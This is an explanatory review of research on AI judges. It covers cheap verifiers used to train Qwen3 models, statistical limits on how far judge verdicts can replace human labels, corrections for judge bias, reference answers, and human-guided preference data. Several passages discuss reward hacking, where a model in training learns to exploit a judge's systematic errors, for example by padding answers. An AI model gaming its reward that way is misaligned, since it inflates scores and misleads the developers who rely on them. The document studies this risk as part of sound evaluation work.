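Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that models can improve a great deal even when the judges used in training are quite inaccurate. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with rewards based on a judge's decision about whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. Three much more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as references for both the judges' verdicts and the trained models' answers.

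The table gives results for some of the 12 judges on hard medical questions. Agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts that matched the references. The other columns show the trained models' scores, out of 1.

| Judge | Agreement | Score of 8B model | Score of 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
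| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the references on about a fifth of criteria, yet no other judge trained an 8B model that did better on these questions. It cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all subjects, models trained against it improved on average 95% as much as those trained against the best judge in each comparison. The study never trained a model against the expensive references, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

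Agreement with the references still mattered when it was very low. LFM2 24B matched them about half the time, less often than a judge that always answered "not met" would have. When trained against LFM2, the 8B model improved slightly, but the 1.7B model collapsed, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. LFM2's verdicts may not have caused the 8B model's improvement, since Plesner and colleagues mention earlier research in which another Qwen model improved with purely random rewards.

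The Qwen3 8B judge agreed with the references nearly as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but every model trained with it got worse. The team didn't find the cause. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The two kinds of result are compatible, because the number of errors matters less than whether they push the model in a consistent direction. Suppose a judge marks answers 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but flips each mark at random with probability e. On average, a right answer earns 1 − e and a wrong one earns e. The difference between them is

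(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

When 20% of marks are flipped, a right answer still scores 0.6 higher on average than a wrong one. The training signal is noisier, but the model still moves in the right direction, and the errors don't favor any style of answer. The difference disappears only when 50% of marks are flipped. This fits an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues report, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of coding test results lowered a model's score by only about one point.

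A systematic error can be far rarer and do more damage. Imagine that one answer in a thousand contains something that always wins full marks from the judge without deserving them. In a fixed test of 738 answers, the number Liu and colleagues used, there is a 48% chance that no such answer appears, and one or two would hardly change the judge's agreement score. But suppose each training step raises the odds of such an answer by 1%:

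| Training step | Share of answers that exploit the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 5% |
| 700 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Real training isn't this regular, and the 1% is invented. But the pattern resembles what happened with the reasoning judges, where scores climbed slowly for hundreds of steps and then rose quickly. The example also shows how a short run could end before the problem became visible. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on medical questions and 50 on the others, compared with up to 1,200 in the study by Liu and colleagues. The difference in training is smaller than the step counts suggest, because the shorter runs used a learning rate five times as high.

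The low-cost judges' errors were ordinary language-model mistakes, so they weren't purely random either, and some probably favoured particular kinds of answer. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900 on both, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off, depending on the run. The extra text might have contained useful detail, or the models might have learned that more text satisfies more criteria. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for reward hacking, and their judges and three reference models could share a preference for longer answers.

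The studies also differ in how their judges score answers. A rubric with many separately scored criteria may be harder to exploit than a single overall score, because a misleading answer has to win on each criterion. Rubrics failed in the earlier study, but its judge read the whole list and gave one score, so that failure doesn't rule this out. Training a model against the low-cost judges for 1,000 steps or more, while people read samples of its answers, would show whether separate criteria prevent reward hacking or only delay it.

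## How many human labels are still needed

A developer can have an AI judge grade all of a model's answers and also ask people to grade some of them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many human labels the judge's verdicts can save in measuring how good a model is.

They treat every answer as either right or wrong. This covers exam questions, safety tests and contests between two chatbots, where an answer either wins or doesn't. The argument uses four quantities:

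- The model's true score, b, is the share of its answers that are right according to labels the developer trusts.
- The judge's score is the share of answers that the judge approves.
- Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the trusted label.
- Judge bias is the judge's score minus the true score.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a judge approves 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the verdicts would be:

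| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The judge is correct about 680 + 120 answers, so agreement is 80%. It gives the model a score of 76%, so its bias is −4 points.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge can agree with the trusted labels on most answers and still rank models wrongly. If it agrees on 90% of answers and all its errors are in the same direction, the score it gives a model is off by 10 points. It could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so its ranking is only certain to be right if the models' true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99%.

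Dorner and colleagues prove that a bias favouring weaker models over stronger ones can reverse a ranking, whereas a bias that is the same for every model doesn't affect it. Suppose a judge marks 100 true-or-false questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, 70 of which are right. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, while model B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. The judge approves those 70 answers from both models. On the other 30 questions, where its own answers are wrong, it rejects every right answer and approves every wrong one. Model A therefore scores 90 and model B scores 80, although their true scores are 80 and 90.

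Something similar happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of questions, to grade the ten leading models of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not reversed. Each question has four options, so the judge and the model it grades can choose different wrong answers, and the judge doesn't approve every mistake. The experiment may overstate the danger for written answers, because a judge that reads a model's reasoning might detect an error in the judge's own answer.

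As in training, a judge's random errors do less harm than its systematic ones. In another test, a simulated judge gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It agreed with the answer key far less often than Llama did but ranked the models almost perfectly.

### Correcting the judge with a few labels

One remedy is to measure the judge's bias on a small labelled sample and remove it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

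corrected score = judge's score on unlabelled answers + (true score − judge's score, both on labelled answers)

In the example, the judge scores the model at 76% and underrates it by 4 points, so the corrected score is 80%. The corrected score is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is.

It can still be imprecise, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the bias. With this judge, the corrected score from 1,000 labels is actually less precise than the plain average of the labels. It is about as precise as an average of 806 labels, so using the judge this way wastes almost a fifth of the human work. A better version gives the judge less weight:

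estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

The difference in brackets suggests whether the labelled answers happened to be better or worse than the rest. In the example, the best λ is about 0.39 if there are plenty of unlabelled answers. If the judge approves 78% of the labelled answers and 76% of the others, the labelled ones were probably slightly better than average, so the estimate comes down by about 0.8 points (0.39 × 2).

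With the best λ, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example, 68% of answers are both right and approved. If the two verdicts were unrelated, this would be 80% × 76% = 60.8%. The difference, 0.072, is the covariance, and dividing its square by the two variances gives

ρ² = 0.072² / (0.16 × 0.1824) ≈ 0.18

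The limit is therefore about 1.22, so 1,000 labels are at most as useful as about 1,216 would be without the judge. Millions of extra judge verdicts can't raise this limit. They make the judge's own score very precise, but the developer still needs human labels to find out how that score relates to the truth.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the labelled answers are a random sample, the verdicts are all yes or no, and the method doesn't model how the verdicts depend on the question. They also show that a judge with high agreement doesn't necessarily save any labels. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. Agreement is 82% and the bias is zero, but the judge saves no labels because its verdicts are uncorrelated with whether the answers are right.

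Correcting the judge is worthwhile even when it saves few labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using human and automatic scores. Scores from a judge called GEMBA produced very narrow 95% confidence intervals, which contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

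### The factor-of-two limit

The main theorem applies the formula to a judge that is no better at its task than the model is at answering. If

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels.

The table of 1,000 answers helps explain why. Agreement and the model's true score both include the right answers that the judge approves. Agreement also includes the wrong answers it rejects, while the true score includes the right answers it rejects. So if agreement is no higher than the true score, at least half of the answers the judge rejects are right, as in the table, where 120 of the 240 rejected answers were right. A rejection from such a judge is poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

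The most useful judge that meets the condition rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. The limit is then twice the model's accuracy, which is 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time and close to 2 only for a nearly perfect model. If the judge's abilities are contained within the model's, as with the true-or-false questions, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit is only 1.125.

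The table below gives the number of labels needed to measure a model with a true score of 80%, for different margins of error at 95% confidence. It assumes an unlimited supply of judge verdicts.

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With the judge in the example | With the best judge the condition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 246 | 202 | 154 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 1,264 | 960 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 5,055 | 3,842 |

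Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a fully confident correct verdict on a program. At that price, getting a margin of error of two points would cost about $13,800 with human labels alone, and using the judge in the example would save about $2,500 of that. The developer's choice of margin affects the cost far more, since halving it requires four times as many labels.

### Savings with real judges

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges and models from 2024. On MMLU, it was below two, often far below, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with expert votes as the truth and GPT-4 as the judge, the limit came close to two for some models but never reached it.

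Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, this raised the factor for every model, but it passed two only for models clearly weaker than the judge. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

The judges in these tests are old, but the same calculation applies to newer judges on material that is hard for them. Suppose 80% of a model's proofs were valid, and judges graded them as accurately as they graded the deliberately difficult proofs in AdvancedMathBench. GPT-5.5 would agree with the experts on 78% of proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 85%. Yet with either judge, 100 expert labels would be only as useful as about 125 labels without it. Claude agrees more often because it approves nearly every proof, which is usually correct when most proofs are valid but reveals little about which proofs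 are invalid.

Adding more AI judges helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) had 32 models label language questions on which people often disagree, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the models' mix of labels with that of a large group of people. On three sets of questions, the 32 models matched the group only as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels per question. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise these figures to an estimated maximum of 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The study measured how well the models reflected the division of opinion, not whether their answers were correct, so a panel might do better on questions with definite answers.

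### Choosing which answers people label

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, but a developer can use the judge to choose which answers they label. In the example, 89% of the approved answers are right, so labeling another one usually reveals little. Labels on rejected answers are more informative because only half of those answers are right. Rejected answers make up 24% of the total. If they get 34% of the labels, and the developer weights the two groups by their true sizes, 1,000 labels are as informative as about 1,280 would be without the judge, compared with 1,216 for a random sample.

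*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on real human labels, including votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings from HelpSteer3. Its reference method divides the answers into ten bands by the judge's score, takes a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels with each band weighted by its size. The judge's scores affect only which answers people label, so the judge's bias can't enter the result. When people labelled a quarter of the answers, the best fixed correction described above reduced the remaining squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, because sampling by band had already used most of the same information.

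Giving some bands extra labels sometimes helped more, but it could also increase the error, because bands where the judge was confident but human verdicts varied a lot got too few labels. Reducing the error in each model's score also didn't always make the best model easier to identify. The team recommends starting with proportional sampling and adding complications only if they improve the result the developer needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate, before a study begins, how many human ratings it needs, with more for the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly.

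A developer comparing two models can also save labels by having people grade both models' answers to the same questions. In the translation study by Gao and colleagues, grading the two systems on different texts raised the variance of human-only comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. The number of labels needed rises in the same proportion, so using the same questions can matter more than which judge the developer picks.

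### Ways around the limit

The limit rises above two if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε. The limit is four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, and 20 for one that makes a tenth as many. A real judge may fall well short of these limits.

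A judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as when TIR-Judge ran a few lines of code to count the letters in an answer. Sometimes there are also enough data to train a specialised judge, although training doesn't always help, and RM-R1 became worse at judging code. A developer may also be testing a small, cheap model with a much stronger judge, but no such judge is available for the strongest models, which developers most need to measure.

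Answer keys remove the problem for checkable questions because a program can supply the true label for every question. The theorem still holds, but the developer doesn't need a judge to reduce the number of true labels required.

A developer could also save labels by knowing the judge's error rates in advance. If the judge approves a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

true score = (judge's score − f) / (t − f)

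In the example, this gives (0.76 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.80 without any new human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that with exact knowledge of the error rates, n human labels and N further judge verdicts, the value of the labels grows in large samples by a factor of

1 + (N / n) × ρ²

With 1,000 labels and 100,000 judge verdicts, the factor in the example is nearly 19, and it keeps rising as the judge gives more verdicts.

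But nobody knows the error rates exactly. If the developer believed that the judge approved 35% of wrong answers when it really approved 40%, the estimate would be 82% instead of 80%, and collecting more verdicts would not correct it. Using rates measured on an older model risks this kind of error. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the answering models got stronger, so old rates would tend to overestimate a new model's accuracy.

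Shen and colleagues therefore use the human labels to estimate a plausible range for each error rate, and keep the final estimate consistent with those ranges. This adds a small bias but reduces random error. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other ways of combining human and judge labels. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, but the method still needs some. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also treats a human-labelled sample as essential for correcting a judge, and finds that corrected judging is more precise than human grading alone only under certain conditions.

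The theorem applies to cheap human verdicts as well as AI ones, so replacing an AI judge with crowd workers does not always avoid the limit. If the crowd's majority verdicts are less accurate than the model they are grading, they can at best double the value of expert labels.

### Reference answers that people have checked

People can also make the judge's task easier by giving it a correct answer to compare with. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The team collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Forty were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts wrote the other 160 on business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the team dropped the 13% of answers without a clear verdict.

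MT-Bench already came with reference answers by GPT-4, but the team found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, with the explanation that its corners lay on a straight line.

The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the analysts when it had to choose the correct answer from a pair. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

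| Reference answer | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own reference answers, its overall agreement improved, but it stayed close to chance on the questions it had got wrong. The overall figure alone would not have shown this. With human references, GPT-4o judged those questions almost as well as the others.

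Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with human references can beat a strong judge with its own. When judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.52. GPT-4o did better when judges compared pairs of answers, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

A model can write the reference answers, as long as they are correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.61 with its checked answers as references and 0.69 with human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but people still have to write the references for questions that no model gets right.

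Each finance question took about an hour to create, so the set of 160 took about 160 hours. Three analysts marking every answer must give 480 verdicts for each new model, whereas the reference answers can be reused. Reference answers also meet one of the conditions for avoiding the factor-of-two limit, because comparing an answer with a correct one is easier than solving the problem.

References work best when a question has only one acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge a reference answer raised its accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, from 64.5% to 91.9% on 500 pairs. Some of that gain was easy because correct answers repeated the reference. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was small enough that it might have been chance.

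*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges also often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The references in that test had been deliberately replaced with wrong ones, and a judge that overrules a wrong reference may help the developer. But the same habit would be harmful when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, which is when the reference matters most.

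### Using human labels to guide AI labels

The theorem is about measuring models, so it doesn't limit how much a few human labels can improve a judge's training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide AI labelling on a very large scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and cleaned them in two stages. The first stage had eight rounds, each with these steps:

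1. People labelled some pairs carefully, and language models labelled others.
2. The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
3. A search found unlabelled pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes.
4. Several language models labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples.

This produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining pairs without further human help. The team kept 26 million pairs in all.

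The team compared several ways of filtering new pairs in the first round to see what the human work contributed. Filtering by people raised the reward model's average test score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over their filtering without them, so the human labels also helped with pairs that people hadn't read. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced no improvement over the small set the team had started with.

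The finished model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.3% on the human votes in PPE Preference, where the 70B version of J1 had scored 66.3%. A judge can therefore score well above J1 on these votes, even though they are noisy. The Skywork model also beat J1 on JudgeBench, 80.0% to 60.0%. Human guidance can't explain the whole gap, because Skywork trained on 26 million pairs and J1 on 22,000. Some of the public collections might also include votes like those in PPE Preference.

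By contrast, HelpSteer2's human labels hardly helped when Meta's team mixed them with constructed pairs. This may be because HelpSteer2 was a general collection, whereas Skywork's process concentrated on pairs like the ones its reward model got wrong.

How people labelled also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, the same annotators worked in three ways on similar sets of pairs:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
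|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes by a language model on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but they could look up facts and have an AI assistant run code. Labels made this way improved the reward model eight times as much as labels from annotators who only read the answers. Each label presumably took longer and cost more, but a developer with a fixed budget may do better to buy fewer labels and give annotators the time and tools to get them right.
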